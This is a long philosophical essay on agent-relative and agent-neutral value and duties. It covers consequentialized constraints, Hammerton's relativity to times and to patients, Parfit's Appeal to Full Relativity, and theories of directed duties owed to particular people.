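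The other main reply explains value by fitting attitudes, so that an outcome is good if it is fitting to desire it. It is fitting for a father to want his own child's happiness more than another child's, so different outcomes can be good relative to different people. Schroeder objects that on this account an outcome can be neutrally good only if it is good relative to everyone. The relative theorist wants to say that Hema's killing the one would be neutrally better but worse relative to her. That would make it better relative to everyone, including her, and also worse relative to her.

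Jussi Suikkanen avoids the contradiction by defining neutral value as value relative to an impartial spectator, so that Hema and the spectator can disagree. Smith instead distinguishes the features that make an outcome good. If a falling tree just misses Pia, everyone can be glad that a child escaped, and Fred can also be glad that his own child did. Similarly, of the 10 units that Hema's killing counts for, we can assign 1 to the fact that someone kills an innocent person and 9 to the fact that she is the killer. The 1 is neutral and the 9 is relative, and both contribute to a single ranking for Hema. Smith's reply seems better because it doesn't depend on deciding what an imaginary spectator would want.

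These replies show that the notion is coherent, but they don't restore the appeal of the original idea. People found it compelling that they should make the world as good as possible, and that is not obviously the same idea as "it is permissible to do what one ought to prefer." McNaughton and Rawling, in *Value and Agent-Relative Reasons*, treat it as central to consequentialism that an outcome's value doesn't depend on the agent's point of view.

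### Löschke's neutral value

On Löschke's view, all value may be neutral while the strength of people's reasons can vary, so the disputed notion of agent-relative value is unnecessary. In the antivenom case, each child's life has the same value, and it is simply better to save two. But Fred's reason to save Pia is three times as strong as a stranger's, so he ought to save her. The verdicts are the same as in the table, although the 3 now measures the strength of his reason instead of the value of the outcome.

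On Löschke's account, Fred ought to bring about the worse of two outcomes, so the account doesn't help someone who wants to keep the compelling idea. Someone who doesn't need that idea may well find the account simpler for parents. It is more awkward for constraints. Fred's reason is stronger because he is Pia's father, but Hema has no such relationship with the one stranger, so she would need a reason ten times as strong as anyone else's merely because she would be the killer.

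### Does the ranking explain the constraint?

Reproducing a theory's verdicts is too easy to count as explaining them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that other theories can use the same method. Someone who thinks acts are right when they accord with God's will can reproduce Kant's verdicts by adding that God wills us to respect humanity. A ranking of outcomes explains a verdict only if we have some reason to accept the ranking apart from the verdict.

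There is such a reason in the parent's case. Fred should hope that the stranger gives Pia the antivenom, even though the stranger ought to save the other two. So our judgment about what Fred should prefer is not just a copy of a judgment about what someone ought to do. Emet, who rejects relative value as an account of constraints, agrees that parents have special reason to prefer that their own children do well.

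The 10 for Hema's own killing has no comparable support. Emet assumes that the worse an outcome is, the more it deserves to be disfavoured. The 10 would then imply that Hema should disfavour a murder she commits far more than a similar murder by someone else, which seems to overestimate her own importance. We don't give our own good deeds this extra weight. If Jane could help John slightly more than you could, it would be vain to prefer that you help him. Emet thinks the reason not to kill comes from the victim, who has a claim on how Hema treats him, not on which outcome she favours. She may therefore have reason to favour an outcome that she isn't permitted to bring about.

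Defenders of the ranking can accept that the reason starts with the victim. On Portmore's view, Hema's duty to respect the stranger gives her a duty to prefer not to use him as a mere means, and this preference makes it wrong to kill him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rightly says that a reason can come from a preference that itself comes from the victim's value. But respect for the stranger seems to forbid killing him even without the preference, so it is unclear what the preference adds. Defenders also appeal to Hema's special responsibility for her own acts, since she should blame herself more for breaking a promise than for letting two other people break theirs. This has some force, but people usually blame themselves for what they already think was wrong.

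The time index makes the difficulty worse, because Raskolnikov has to prefer killing three people later to killing one now. It is hard to see why anyone would think he should have this preference unless they had already decided he must not kill now. This suggests that the ranking describes the constraint but does not explain it. Someone will disagree if they believe that every act aims to make the world go a certain way and that all reasons for acting come from reasons to want outcomes. But this is a general theory of action, which the ranking presupposes and cannot support.

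Rewriting a theory as consequentialism can still be useful. Seth Lazar rewrites his own deontological theory this way so that he can apply decision theory to cases where people don't know what their acts will lead to. Suppose that Hema can stop the gang's five killings by locking a door, with a 30 per cent chance of killing an innocent person behind it. Each killing by the gang counts as 1, so doing nothing has a badness of 5. If a killing by Hema counts as 10, the expected badness of locking the door is 3, so she should lock it. If it counts as 100, the expected badness is 30, so she should not. Either weight fits the judgment that she may not kill one person to stop five killings but may do so to stop a thousand. That judgment is about cases where the outcomes are known, and it doesn't settle the risky case, so whoever chooses the weight also has to decide how much risk of killing is acceptable.

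## Relativity to times and to the people affected

In John Broome's terms, a rule is moment-relative if it gives the same person different aims at different times, and moment-neutral if it does not. Consequentialists who think that Raskolnikov may not kill one person now to prevent his own later killings have to rank outcomes relative to times as well as agents.

### A variable for times

In his thesis, Hammerton adds a variable t, which stands for any moment, to the canonical form:

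(x)(t)(x must at t {verb} that [...])

A rule is moment-relative if and only if the brackets contain an ineliminable t that the opening quantifier binds. The t outside the brackets makes no difference, because requiring something of people means requiring it of them at every moment, so we can rewrite every rule to include that t.

Hammerton's examples concern promises, but we can write two rules against killing in the same way:

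- K1: (x)(t)(x must at t act such that [x does not kill innocent people at t])
- K2: (x)(t)(x must at t, as far as x can, bring it about that [x kills as few innocent people as possible])

Both rules are agent-relative, because both have an ineliminable x in the brackets, but only K1 has a t there as well. Suppose Raskolnikov could kill one person on Monday and would otherwise kill three on Thursday. On Monday, K1 gives him the aim that he not kill on Monday, so he must not kill the one. On Thursday, it gives him the aim that he not kill on Thursday. K2, which is rule (9) in another form, gives him the same aim on both days, that he kill as few people as possible over his whole life, so it requires him to kill the one on Monday.

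Rule (1), as Hammerton first translated it, requires x to act such that [x does not kill innocent people], with no time specified. Raskolnikov will break that rule whatever he does on Monday, so it doesn't settle what he should do then. Johnson (2019), in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, makes the same criticism of the usual answer to the paradox of constraints. Even if each person has a reason not to kill, rather than to reduce killing in general, we still don't know what someone should do when she can avoid killing five people only by killing one. To get an answer, we have to read the constraint as K1 or K2. In *Consequentializing Constraints*, Portmore contrasts an outright restriction on a type of act with a goal like K2's, which is to perform as few such acts as possible oneself.

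### Broome's miners

A rule can be moment-relative without being agent-relative. Broome imagines a rule that whenever a miner is trapped, everyone must do whatever gives him the best chance of rescue, even if more miners will die later as a result. Suppose a town has a rescue fund, and two miners are trapped today. Spending the whole fund might save them but would leave nothing to save the ten miners the town expects to be trapped by a collapse next year. The rule requires the town to spend the money now.

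In canonical form, everyone must at t bring it about that [rescuers save the miners who are trapped at t]. The brackets contain no x, so Fred and Hema have the same aim today. Next year they will share an aim again, but it will concern different miners. We can't replace "trapped at t" with "trapped at some time", because the town would then have to keep the money for the ten.

Moment-relative concerns need not favour the present. Hammerton points out that many people would rather have had a very painful experience yesterday than be about to have a moderately painful one. If both were past, or both future, they would prefer the moderate one. Their ranking therefore depends on whether each pain is past or future when they consider it. This seems to apply only to one's own pain. If someone he loves either had a very painful operation yesterday or will have a less painful one today, Hammerton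 would prefer her to have the less painful one.

### One promise to Marvin

In 2016, Hammerton proposed a third distinction, which concerns the people an act affects, whom philosophers call moral patients. In his main case, Alfred has promised to send his colleague Marvin a report by tonight. Alfred has also made five equally important promises that he has to keep by tomorrow. He hasn't started on any of them, and he can keep tomorrow's five only if he breaks tonight's.

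Suppose first that Alfred made the five promises to five other colleagues. Hammerton expects people who accept an agent-relative constraint against breaking promises to disagree about this case. Some will think that Alfred should break one promise instead of five, because he would wrong fewer people and it doesn't matter which promise comes due first. Others will think that he would be using Marvin to keep his commitments to other people. They may add that Alfred isn't allowed to break a promise to stop five other people from breaking theirs, so breaking one to improve his own record would be too partial to himself.

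Now suppose that he made all six promises to Marvin. Many people who thought he should send the report in the first case will think he should break that promise in the second. Marvin would rather have five promises kept and one broken than the reverse, and he can't complain that Alfred neglected him for someone else's benefit. Hammerton represents this pair of judgments with two rules:

- Each agent must minimize her own promise-breaking to the same person.
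- Each agent, at each moment, must not break a promise to one person to bring about less promise-breaking to other people.

He calls both rules patient-relative, because they refer to whether the people affected are the same person or different people. Formally, a rule is patient-relative if and only if the brackets in its canonical form contain an ineliminable identity sign, either = or ≠. He translates the second rule roughly as follows:

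(x)(t)(x must ensure at t that [(y)(z)(if y ≠ z, x does not break a promise to y at t in order to keep more promises overall to z)])

If y is Marvin and z is another colleague, the rule forbids Alfred from breaking tonight's promise. Here "more promises" must mean more than Alfred would otherwise keep to z, since he has made only one promise to each of the five. If y and z are both Marvin, the condition y ≠ z is false and the rule doesn't apply. If we delete the condition, the rule forbids the trade in both cases, so the identity sign can't be eliminated.

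The formal test works less well for the first rule. We could write its content as [(y)(x breaks as few promises to y as possible)], which has no identity sign, because repeating the letter y is enough to ensure that we count each person's promises separately. The test would then classify the rule as patient-neutral, although this is the rule that tells Alfred to consider Marvin's six promises together. Hammerton's informal definition, that a patient-relative rule refers ineliminably to the identity of the people affected, seems better.

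Theft is another example. Suppose Rudi has set up a scam that will take $100 from Suki's bank account on five occasions, and he can stop it only by stealing $100 from her now. Many people would say he should steal the $100, but that he may not steal from Suki to prevent his own later thefts from five other people.

Hammerton thinks that several moral theories could support these judgments. On T. M. Scanlon's view, for example, an act is wrong if it violates any principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Marvin could reasonably reject a principle that lets Alfred sacrifice his promise for five other people, but he has no reason to reject one that lets Alfred do so for Marvin's own benefit.

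The idea that we may harm someone for his own greater good but not for the greater good of others can't explain all such rules, because some have nothing to do with anyone's good. For example, someone who believes in punishing the guilty for its own sake might let a criminal escape punishment for one crime so that she will be punished for several later ones, but refuse to let her escape so that several other criminals will be punished.

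### Eight combinations

These distinctions give eight combinations, and Hammerton illustrates each with a rule about promises. In the table, N stands for neutral and R for relative.

| | Agent | Time | Patient | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N | N | N | Minimize everyone's promise-breaking. |
| 2 | N | N | R | Minimize everyone's promise-breaking to the same person. |
| 3 | N | R | N | Minimize everyone's promise-breaking at the present moment. |
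| 4 | N | R | R | Minimize everyone's promise-breaking to the same person at the present moment. |
| 5 | R | N | N | Minimize your own promise-breaking. |
| 6 | R | N | R | Minimize your own promise-breaking to the same person. |
| 7 | R | R | N | Never break a promise, whatever happens later. |
| 8 | R | R | R | Never break a promise to someone, whatever happens to that person later. |

Row 2 is the least familiar. Suppose that five other people will keep their promises to Marvin only if Alfred breaks his. Row 2 requires Alfred to break his promise, since Marvin will be better off overall. Some people will object that it is unfair to make Alfred do something wrong because of what others would otherwise do. Hammerton supposes that Alfred can't reach Marvin to ask to be released from the promise.

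According to Hammerton, the only entailment in the table is from row 7 to row 8. Row 8 forbids Alfred to break tonight's promise so that he can keep more promises to Marvin later. Row 7 forbids him to break it for any later benefit, so it forbids everything that row 8 does. Row 8 doesn't entail row 7, because it doesn't rule out breaking the promise to benefit other people.

Row 1 does not similarly entail row 2, because the two can conflict. Suppose that if Alfred breaks his promise to Marvin, other people will keep two promises to Marvin that they would otherwise have broken, but will break five promises to other colleagues. If we apply row 2 only to Marvin, it requires Alfred to break his promise, while row 1 requires him to keep it.

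These results depend on the wording of the examples. Row 1 does entail a narrower patient-relative rule, under which people must minimize promise-breaking whenever all the promises at stake are to one person. Row 7 entails row 8 because a ban without exceptions includes every narrower ban.

Rules with the same labels can also require different things. The rule in row 8 forbids Alfred to break tonight's promise for Marvin's own benefit, a trade that many people think he should make. The rule against breaking a promise to one person for the benefit of others has the same three labels but doesn't apply to that trade.

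### Parfit's appeal to full relativity

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit attacks the Self-interest Theory by asking whether a theory that is relative to agents must also be relative to times. According to the Self-interest Theory, each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself over his whole life. People may therefore favour themselves over others, but not the present over other times. On the simplest version of its rival, the Present-aim Theory, each person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil his present desires.

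Suppose that Fred, at 30, wants to spend all his savings on a boat, and that he will want the money when he is 60. A self-interest theorist says that Fred can rationally ignore Hema's desires, because they aren't his, but that he can't ignore the desires he will have at 60. A present-aim theorist can ask why he can't ignore those too, since they aren't his desires now.

Parfit's argument depends on an analogy between "I", which refers to a particular person, and "now", which refers to a particular time. Someone deciding what to do asks "What shall I do now?" Parfit concludes that a theory should treat "I" and "now" alike. In its modest form, the argument is only that if reasons can be relative to agents, they can also be relative to times. In its bolder form, it is that reasons must be relative to both if they are relative to either. Parfit calls a theory that is relative to agents but not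 to times "incompletely relative", and his objection to such theories the Appeal to Full Relativity. He adds that self-interest theorists can't easily defend themselves, because an argument that reasons must hold at all times may also show that reasons must hold for all people.

Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, finds the Self-interest Theory implausible but doubts that its supporters have to justify treating the two relations differently. He points out that Parfit, without argument, gives pain an importance he wouldn't give to the smell of eucalyptus. Parfit thinks that difference is obvious, but self-interest theorists may think the same about theirs.

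Hammerton also finds the analogy weak. He argues that it seems to extend to "here", so that a fully relative morality would have to be relative to places, which is very hard to believe. Parfit's answer to this was that a person can't be in two places at once, so once we know who is acting and when, we don't need to add where.

Hammerton's main objection, which he made in his 2016 article, comes from the second version of Marvin's case:

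1. Alfred should break tonight's promise to Marvin to keep tomorrow's five to Marvin.
2. The constraint that applies to him is still agent-relative, because it concerns his own promises.
3. But it gives no priority to tonight's promise, so it is moment-neutral.
4. A plausible moral rule can therefore be incompletely relative.
5. If so, incomplete relativity is not a good enough reason to reject the Self-interest Theory.

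Step 3 is open to question, because another rule gives the same verdict: at each moment, break as few promises as possible, over time, to the people to whom you have promises to keep at that moment. The t in this rule cannot be eliminated, because the rule gives no weight to people to whom Alfred will make promises only in the future. The rule is therefore relative to both agents and times, but it counts tonight's promise and tomorrow's equally when both are to Marvin. Parfit similarly allows that a person may care more now about the people he loves now, while giving equal weight to every part of their lives.

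Parfit's treatment of morality creates a bigger problem for his argument. He says that agent-relative moral theories pass the test, even though they state a parent's duty to his children without the word "now". Doctors' duties need the word because they are owed to the people who are their patients now, but parents' duties don't, because their children can't exist without being their children. A self-interest theorist could use the same defence. Fred can't exist without being Fred, so his relation to himself can't end either. Parfit might reply with his view of personal identity, on which a person's relation to his own future is less deep than we assume. But he intended the Appeal to Full Relativity to work without any such view.

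### Consistency over time

There may also be a positive reason to treat people and times differently. Cote (2021), in *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations*, uses widely accepted constraints on consistent choice to argue that people have a duty to violate fewer rights now if they would otherwise later violate more rights that are at least as stringent. This duty does not extend to other people's violations, so Hema still may not kill one person to stop someone else from killing five.

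The earlier ranking for Raskolnikov illustrates how consistency might matter. On that ranking, a killing that he commits now counts as 10 and any other killing counts as 1. Suppose he learns on Monday that he will be able to kill one person on Wednesday, and that if he doesn't, he will kill three on Friday.

| Considered on | Kill one on Wednesday | Kill three on Friday | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
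| Monday | 1 | 3 | Wednesday's killing |
| Wednesday | 10 | 3 | Friday's killings |

On Monday he should plan to kill on Wednesday, and on Wednesday he should abandon the plan, although he has learned nothing new. On Monday he would also have reason to arrange things so that he couldn't change his mind. If he only aimed to minimize his own killings, he would make the same plan on both days.

A deontologist who accepts K1 but rejects the ranking can avoid this reversal by saying that Raskolnikov shouldn't plan on Monday to do something that will be wrong on Wednesday. But then it is hard to explain why on Monday he should regard three future killings as worse than one.

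We expect Fred's plans on Monday to fit with his plans on Wednesday, but we don't expect them to fit with Hema's in the same way. If consistency over time is a genuine requirement, a constraint can be relative to agents without being relative to times. A present-aim theorist will answer that this requirement assumes people should be neutral between times.

Johnson, unlike Cote, holds that constraints are relative to both agents and times. Steuwer, in *Constraints, You, and Your Victims*, also denies that people may violate a constraint to minimize their own violations, and explains this by the relation between an agent and her would-be victims. On this kind of view, Raskolnikov must consider his relation to the person he would kill now, not how many killings he will have committed by Friday. If so, it may matter whether the present and future victims are the same person, as it did with Marvin.

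### Is patient-relativity a kind of relativity?

In 2020, Hammerton wrote that he had been mistaken to call the phenomenon in Marvin's case relativity. An agent-relative rule gives different aims to people in different positions, and a moment-relative rule gives different aims at different times. Being patient-relative doesn't by itself make a rule do either. Everyone can recognize that Alfred made all six promises to the same man, and this fact can have the same effect on everyone's judgment of what Alfred should do.

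The formalism supports Hammerton's change of mind. We can replace x with Fred or Hema, and t with Monday or Thursday, but the rule about Marvin has no corresponding variable for a patient. Quantifiers inside the brackets bind both y and z, so we can read the bracketed part without first choosing a patient.

The identity sign is also needed to count people. For example, "at most one person goes hungry" means "if y goes hungry and z goes hungry, y = z". By Hammerton's formal test, a rule that as few people as possible should go hungry is therefore patient-relative, while a rule to minimize the number of missed meals is not. This distinction is reasonable if the test is meant to detect whether it matters that ten missed meals all fall on one person. But neither rule is relative to anyone, since both give everyone the same aim at all times.

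In the table of combinations, then, an R in the last column means something different from an R in the first two. Rows 1 and 2 both give everyone a single permanent aim, although they count broken promises differently. Marvin could still have his own ranking of outcomes, on which harm to him counts for more, but Hammerton would classify this as relativity to the person who evaluates the outcomes. Alfred's owing the report to Marvin in particular is a separate matter, because the formula for the rule only distinguishes one promisee from another and does not represent Marvin's claim on Alfred.

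## Duties owed to someone, compared with agent-relative duties

Alfred promised Marvin a report by tonight. Alfred's other colleagues may think he should keep his word, but only Marvin can release him from the promise, insist on it, expect an apology if the report doesn't come, and forgive him afterwards. Darwall (2013), in *Bipolar Obligation*, takes powers like these as signs that a promiser has a duty *to the promisee*, and not merely a duty to do what he promised.

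Philosophers call a duty owed to someone a directed duty. *Directed Duties* (May 2015) defines it as a duty that an agent owes to some party, whom the agent would wrong by violating it. In an example from de Kenessey (2019), someone who gleefully stamps on a sand castle does wrong and also wrongs the person who built it.

Many directed duties, which are duties owed to someone, are also agent-relative. For example, Alfred must keep his own promises, and parents must look after their own children. But a rule is agent-relative because its content refers to the person who must follow it, while a duty is directed because some party has a claim on that person. To find out whether the two properties always occur together, we need a more exact account of claims.

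### Claims and powers

The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld paired duties with claims in 1913. Sergot, in *Normative Positions*, a survey of attempts to formalize Hohfeld's scheme, states the pairing like this:

Right(x, y, F) ↔ Duty(y, x, F)

x has a claim against y that y do F if and only if y owes x a duty to do F. Marvin's claim against Alfred and Alfred's duty to Marvin are the same relation described in two ways, just as "Fred is taller than Hema" and "Hema is shorter than Fred" describe the same relation.

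Marvin's ability to release Alfred is what Hohfeld called a power, meaning an ability to change who owes what to whom. Powers differ from claims and also from permissions. An official may have the power to marry a couple without permission to do so, in which case the marriage is valid although he shouldn't have performed it.

A duty can have some marks of a directed duty without others. According to *The Claimability of Directed Duties*, some duties are owed to a person who has no authority to demand them. Gratitude may be an example. Fred can owe Nina thanks for her help, but thanks given only because she demanded them are worth little. Valentini concludes from this variety that philosophers should stop talking about claim rights in general and name the particular power they mean, such as the power to demand, waive or enforce a duty. That would often be clearer, but it leaves out the fact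 that Marvin and Nina would both be wronged if the duties owed to them were not performed.

May asks what makes a duty owed to one party rather than another. According to control theories, a duty is owed to the party who can waive or enforce it. According to demand theories, it is owed to the party who has the standing to demand it, and according to interest theories, to the party whose interests it serves. May thinks all three face serious difficulties.

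### Thompson's two poles

Thompson (2004), in *What is it to Wrong Someone?*, argues that judgments about what one person owes another have a distinct logical form. He calls "Hema has a duty not to kill" monadic because it ascribes something to one agent. He calls "Hema has a duty to Nina not to kill her" bipolar because it connects two people, like the opposite poles of an electrical apparatus.

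A judgment can mention two people without being bipolar. Suppose someone pries unjustly into your affairs and you lie to him. Thompson thinks you may have done something shameful without wronging him. In that case, "I did wrong in that I lied to you" mentions him only to describe the act. Thompson finds the same contrast in law. A criminal verdict of "guilty" concerns the defendant's relation to the law, and the victim figures in it much as a rare bird or an old building might. In a private lawsuit, the court decides whether the defendant wronged the plaintiff and must compensate her.

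This gives Thompson a new reply to the paradox of constraints. Samuel Scheffler had argued that a requirement against killing is incoherent if it forbids a killing that would prevent several others. Thompson answers that there are many parallel requirements, one for each person to whom people owe something. Hema's duty to the stranger not to kill him is not a duty about killing in general, so it can't require her to keep the number of killings low.

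Thompson's reply makes each requirement coherent on its own, but Hema still has to choose between people. If she also owes the gang's five victims her help, she needs a reason why the stranger's claim not to be killed outweighs their five claims to be saved, and the fact that each duty is owed to someone doesn't give her one.

Other philosophers try to explain directed duties in monadic terms. Joseph Raz's interest theory holds, roughly, that Nina has a right against Hema if some interest of Nina's is a sufficient reason for Hema to have a duty. Thompson cites Frances Kamm's objection that if Hema has a duty to help Nina recover by praying for her, Nina may still have no right that Hema pray, although Nina's interest is the reason for the duty. If Raz replied that the interest has to ground the duty in a special way, so that Hema owes it to Nina, his explanation would assume the relation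 it was supposed to explain.

Stroud, in *Relational Wrongs and the Demands of Justice*, objects that Thompson leaves it obscure what justifies saying that an act wronged someone instead of just being wrong. Thompson also thinks this is a puzzle. Chess, etiquette and private law all have bipolar rules, and their practices determine who counts as a party. In his imaginary version of the Roman Empire, a slave has no standing in the courts but can be wronged at the chessboard. If moral duties also depended on shared practices, it would be hard to see how we could owe anything to outsiders. Thompson can still reply to Stroud that not knowing what makes bipolar judgments true is no reason to confuse them with monadic ones.

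### Darwall, Wallace and the authority to demand

Darwall explains a duty's direction, meaning whom it is owed to, by that person's authority to make demands. In an example he adapts from Joel Feinberg, people in an imaginary society think it wrong to step on someone's foot unless she doesn't mind. Her not minding affects what is permissible, as the weather might, but nobody there thinks she can give or refuse consent. Darwall thinks nobody in such a society yet owes it to her to keep off her foot, because a duty is owed to her only if she has the authority to consent, complain and forgive.

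Darwall calls a reason second-personal if it would not exist without someone's authority to address demands to the agent. That stepping on Nina's foot would hurt her is a reason not to do it whether or not anybody can demand anything. That it would violate her right is a second-personal reason. Darwall distinguishes two kinds of authority:

- *Individual authority* belongs to the person wronged, who may use it or not as she chooses. It goes with resentment.
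- *Representative authority* belongs to everyone as a member of the moral community, and nobody can waive it on the community's behalf. It goes with blame.

So if Fred steps on Nina's foot, only Nina can forgive him, but Hema can also blame him.

R. Jay Wallace objected in 2007 that Darwall has the explanation backwards. When Wallace became indignant at Robert Mugabe's treatment of dissidents in Zimbabwe, he assumed that Mugabe had good reason to treat them humanely, but this reason did not come from Wallace's authority. If anyone's authority mattered, it was that of the dissidents, who were in a privileged position to complain. Wallace suggested that the relation between the dissidents and Mugabe comes first, and that reasons are second-personal because they belong to such relations.

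Darwall replies that if Wallace has no authority to demand anything of Mugabe, then in blaming him Wallace either just informs him of a standard or pressures him without any right to. Neither seems an adequate account of blame. Darwall thinks that in blaming someone we join in a demand that the whole community makes. Wallace might answer that an outsider can support the dissidents' own demand. This is a reasonable account of Mugabe's case, but it fails if some acts are wrong without wronging anyone, since there is then no victim's demand to support. Darwall allows for such acts, perhaps including the wanton destruction of beauty.

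In *The Moral Nexus* (2019), Wallace defends a relational account of morality as a whole, on which moral obligations are owed to people who have corresponding claims. An obvious objection is that some duties don't seem to be owed to anyone. A duty to give to charity, for example, normally leaves the giver free to choose whom to help, so no particular poor person can complain if the money goes to someone else. As Cruft notes, Wallace and Matthew Kramer both argue that such duties are owed to someone after all. In Kramer's version, the potential beneficiaries hold the right disjunctively, so the giver owes the duty to one or another of them. This answers the objection about charity, but it is less convincing about the lie to the intrusive questioner, who is the only obvious person the duty could be owed to and seems to have no claim to the truth.

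### Korsgaard on reasons that two people share

In "The Reasons We Can Share", Korsgaard uses the victim's complaint to argue against the division between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons. Nagel had explained constraints as agent-relative reasons. Korsgaard objects that if Hema's reason not to kill the stranger were only hers, the stranger would have no right to demand that she act on it. He does have that right, so Korsgaard concludes that the reason must belong to both of them.

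She distinguishes two senses in which a value might be neutral. It might exist independently of anyone's point of view, or people might share it. She defends only the second, and she doesn't conclude that the reason is neutral in the sense that the world would be better without the killing. She thinks that people can come to share many reasons that look private. For example, someone whose ambition is to write a good book about Kant wants to write it *herself*, but other people can still see why the book is worth writing and help her with it.

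Korsgaard's argument depends on what "merely mine" means. Hema's reason could be hers in that it gives her the aim that *she* not kill, or in that only she is entitled to appeal to it. The scope test detects only the first. The stranger can demand that Hema not kill him, but the requirement he appeals to is "Hema does not kill him", which gives Fred a different aim. So the argument doesn't show that the constraint is agent-neutral by that test, though it does count against the idea that agent-relative reasons concern only the agent. Lerm reaches a similar result about neo-Kantian theories generally. She finds that on one such theory, reasons are relative in that they depend on agents and neutral in that they are the same for everyone.

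### Two places for an agent in "ought"

The difference between direction and agent-relativity is easier to see if we write requirements with an operator O, for "it ought to be that":

- O[p]: it ought to be that p.
- O(x)[p]: x has the duty that p.
- O(x→y)[p]: x owes it to y that p.

The x after O is the bearer of the duty, and the y after the arrow is the party to whom it is owed. Both are outside the square brackets, so neither affects the scope test.

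Humberstone (1991), in *Two kinds of agent-relativity*, distinguished two things that "ought" can depend on, the bearer of the obligation and the agent's circumstances. Suppose Fred and Hema share a flat and it is Fred's turn to take out the rubbish. If we consider everything the two of them could do, Fred ought to take it out. If we consider only what Hema could do, and Fred is certain not to do it, then it ought to be that she takes it out. But the onus is still on Fred, and she can complain that she had to do his job. Humberstone thinks an honest discussion of what ought to be done should treat as open whatever the participants could influence. If Fred is taking part, they should not treat his laziness as fixed.

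In *The Onus in 'Ought'*, Almotahari and Rabern argue that "ought" needs something like a bearer. They start from the ancient Greek principle that one ought to be wronged by another person rather than wrong them, and consider a case in which either Fred will wrong Hema or Hema will wrong Fred.

1. Applied to Fred, the principle favours the outcome in which Hema wrongs Fred.
2. Applied to Hema, it favours the outcome in which Fred wrongs Hema.
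3. If "ought" only ranks outcomes, with no reference to a bearer, each of these outcomes has to rank above the other.
4. But the principle is coherent, whether or not it is true. So this account of "ought" is missing something.

In *On the Agent-Relativity of 'Ought'*, Lee replies that we can keep the ranking account if the ranking can vary between agents. His version has two settings. One determines which outcomes are compatible with the agent's circumstances and abilities, and the other ranks those outcomes by the agent's obligations. The settings correspond closely to Humberstone's two kinds of relativity, but neither setting records to whom the agent owes an obligation.

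A duty can also belong to someone without requiring that person to act. McNamara (2004), in *Agential obligation as non-agential personal obligation plus agency*, takes an example from Christen Krogh and Henning Herrestad. A manager has a duty that the company's board receive a financial statement every month. A helpful assistant sends it without the manager's consent, which fulfils the duty. The duty's content is just "the board receives the statement", which doesn't mention the manager. McNamara thinks the duty is still the manager's because he may have to answer for it if the statement doesn't arrive.

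### Who is the party owed?

In 1995, Herrestad and Krogh proposed the operator O(x→y), which they read as a duty that x bears for the benefit of y. Sergot points out that adding y to the operator doesn't explain what a beneficiary is, and that the duty might instead be owed to the person who can claim performance. The beneficiary and the claimant are often the same person, but they differ when a promise is made to one person for another's benefit. Suppose Fred promises Hema that he will teach her son Omar to swim on Saturday. Omar gets the benefit, but Hema can release Fred from the promise and Omar can't.

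Herrestad and Krogh have an answer, because they mean that y benefits from x's *having the duty*, not necessarily from what the duty requires. Hema benefits from knowing that Fred has committed himself, since she can make other plans for Saturday. But Omar also benefits from Fred's having the duty, because it makes Fred more likely to turn up, so something else must explain why the duty is owed to Hema.

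David Makinson's suggestion fits this case better. He proposed that x owes y a duty if y has the power to take legal action when x fails to perform it, or, in morality, is entitled to complain. Sergot objects that people can sue, even frivolously, over duties that nobody owes them. The definition would have to require that the action has some prospect of success, and he sees no clear way to define this. The moral version has a similar problem. Omar may well complain if Fred doesn't come, so "entitled to complain" must mean entitled to complain as the person wronged.

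Lars Lindahl made the simplest proposal, which Sergot thinks shows much promise. It defines owing by wronging:

O(x→y)[F] means that, necessarily, if F is not the case, x wrongs y.

If we add that something bad has happened whenever anyone wrongs anyone, it follows that whatever someone owes to another person ought to be the case. Darwall likewise holds that wronging someone is wrong, other things being equal. The person who is owed a duty also has a duty in return, if we accept that anyone who causes another person to wrong her has wronged that person. Suppose Fred owes it to Nina to drive her to the station, and she hides his car keys. If he then wrongs her by failing to drive her, she has wronged him.

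1. Fred doesn't drive Nina, so by the definition he wrongs her.
2. Nina brought this about.
3. By the further principle, she wrongs Fred.
4. So if Fred owes it to Nina to drive her, she owes it to him not to prevent it.

Sergot rightly finds this conclusion plausible, but step 1 is implausible because Nina can hardly complain about a lift that she prevented. The system also implies that if Fred owes it to Nina that the village hall be free on Saturday, Hema can't owe it to Otto that the hall be in use then. But people often make such conflicting promises, and one of the promisees ends up wronged. Lindahl's definition is therefore too simple, although it correctly makes wronging the central mark of a directed duty.

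Treating whoever would be wronged by a duty's violation as the person owed the duty may also count too many people. As Cruft mentions, Nicolas Cornell doubts that someone has to be owed a duty to be wronged by its violation. If Omar waits all Saturday by the pool, Fred has perhaps wronged him too, although Fred promised him nothing. Kramer has tried to refute Cornell.

### Does either notion reduce to the other?

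Agent-relative duties don't have to be directed. Suppose that people have a duty to pursue their own projects, and Fred neglects the novel he has meant to write. The duty is agent-relative because it gives Fred and Hema different aims, but nobody else can complain that Fred has wronged them. If he owes the duty to himself, he should be able to release himself, as Marvin can release Alfred, and a duty that its bearer can cancel whenever he likes is hardly a duty. If he can't release himself, the duty lacks a usual feature of directed duties, and the main reason left for calling it directed is that we want every duty to be owed to someone.

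Nor can we read a duty's direction off its content. Compare Fred's promise to Hema with the same promise made to Omar:

- O(Fred→Hema)[Fred teaches Omar to swim on Saturday]
- O(Fred→Omar)[Fred teaches Omar to swim on Saturday]

The two duties have the same content inside the brackets, so Fred has the same aim under both, but a different person can release him from each. The test for patient-relativity can't distinguish them either, because it depends on identity signs inside the brackets.

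Writing the first duty as O(Fred)[Fred does not wrong Hema by failing to teach Omar] turns it into a plain duty with a relative content, but the direction remains inside the content because "wrong Hema" is itself a bipolar expression. According to *Rights and Demands*, most theorists of rights assume that a directed duty is a plain duty plus some further factor, such as the right-holder's interest or her power to waive the duty. Thompson's objection to Raz suggests that this factor will either be too broad or already contain the direction. The objection doesn't rule out a reduction, but agent-relativity is not the further factor, because both of Fred's promises are equally agent-relative.

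### A duty that is both directed and neutral

Rule (8), the rule about the Supreme Leader, describes a duty that is both agent-neutral and directed. Suppose every agent owes it to the Leader to ensure that no one is disloyal to him, and he may release people from this duty. The duty is neutral because it gives everyone the same aim, and directed because anyone who violated it would wrong the Leader. Such a duty is coherent, although no one should believe that we have it.

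| | Owed to another person | Not owed to another person |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-relative | Fred's promise to Hema to teach Omar | A duty to pursue one's own projects |
| Agent-neutral | Universal loyalty to the Supreme Leader | A duty to maximize general well-being |

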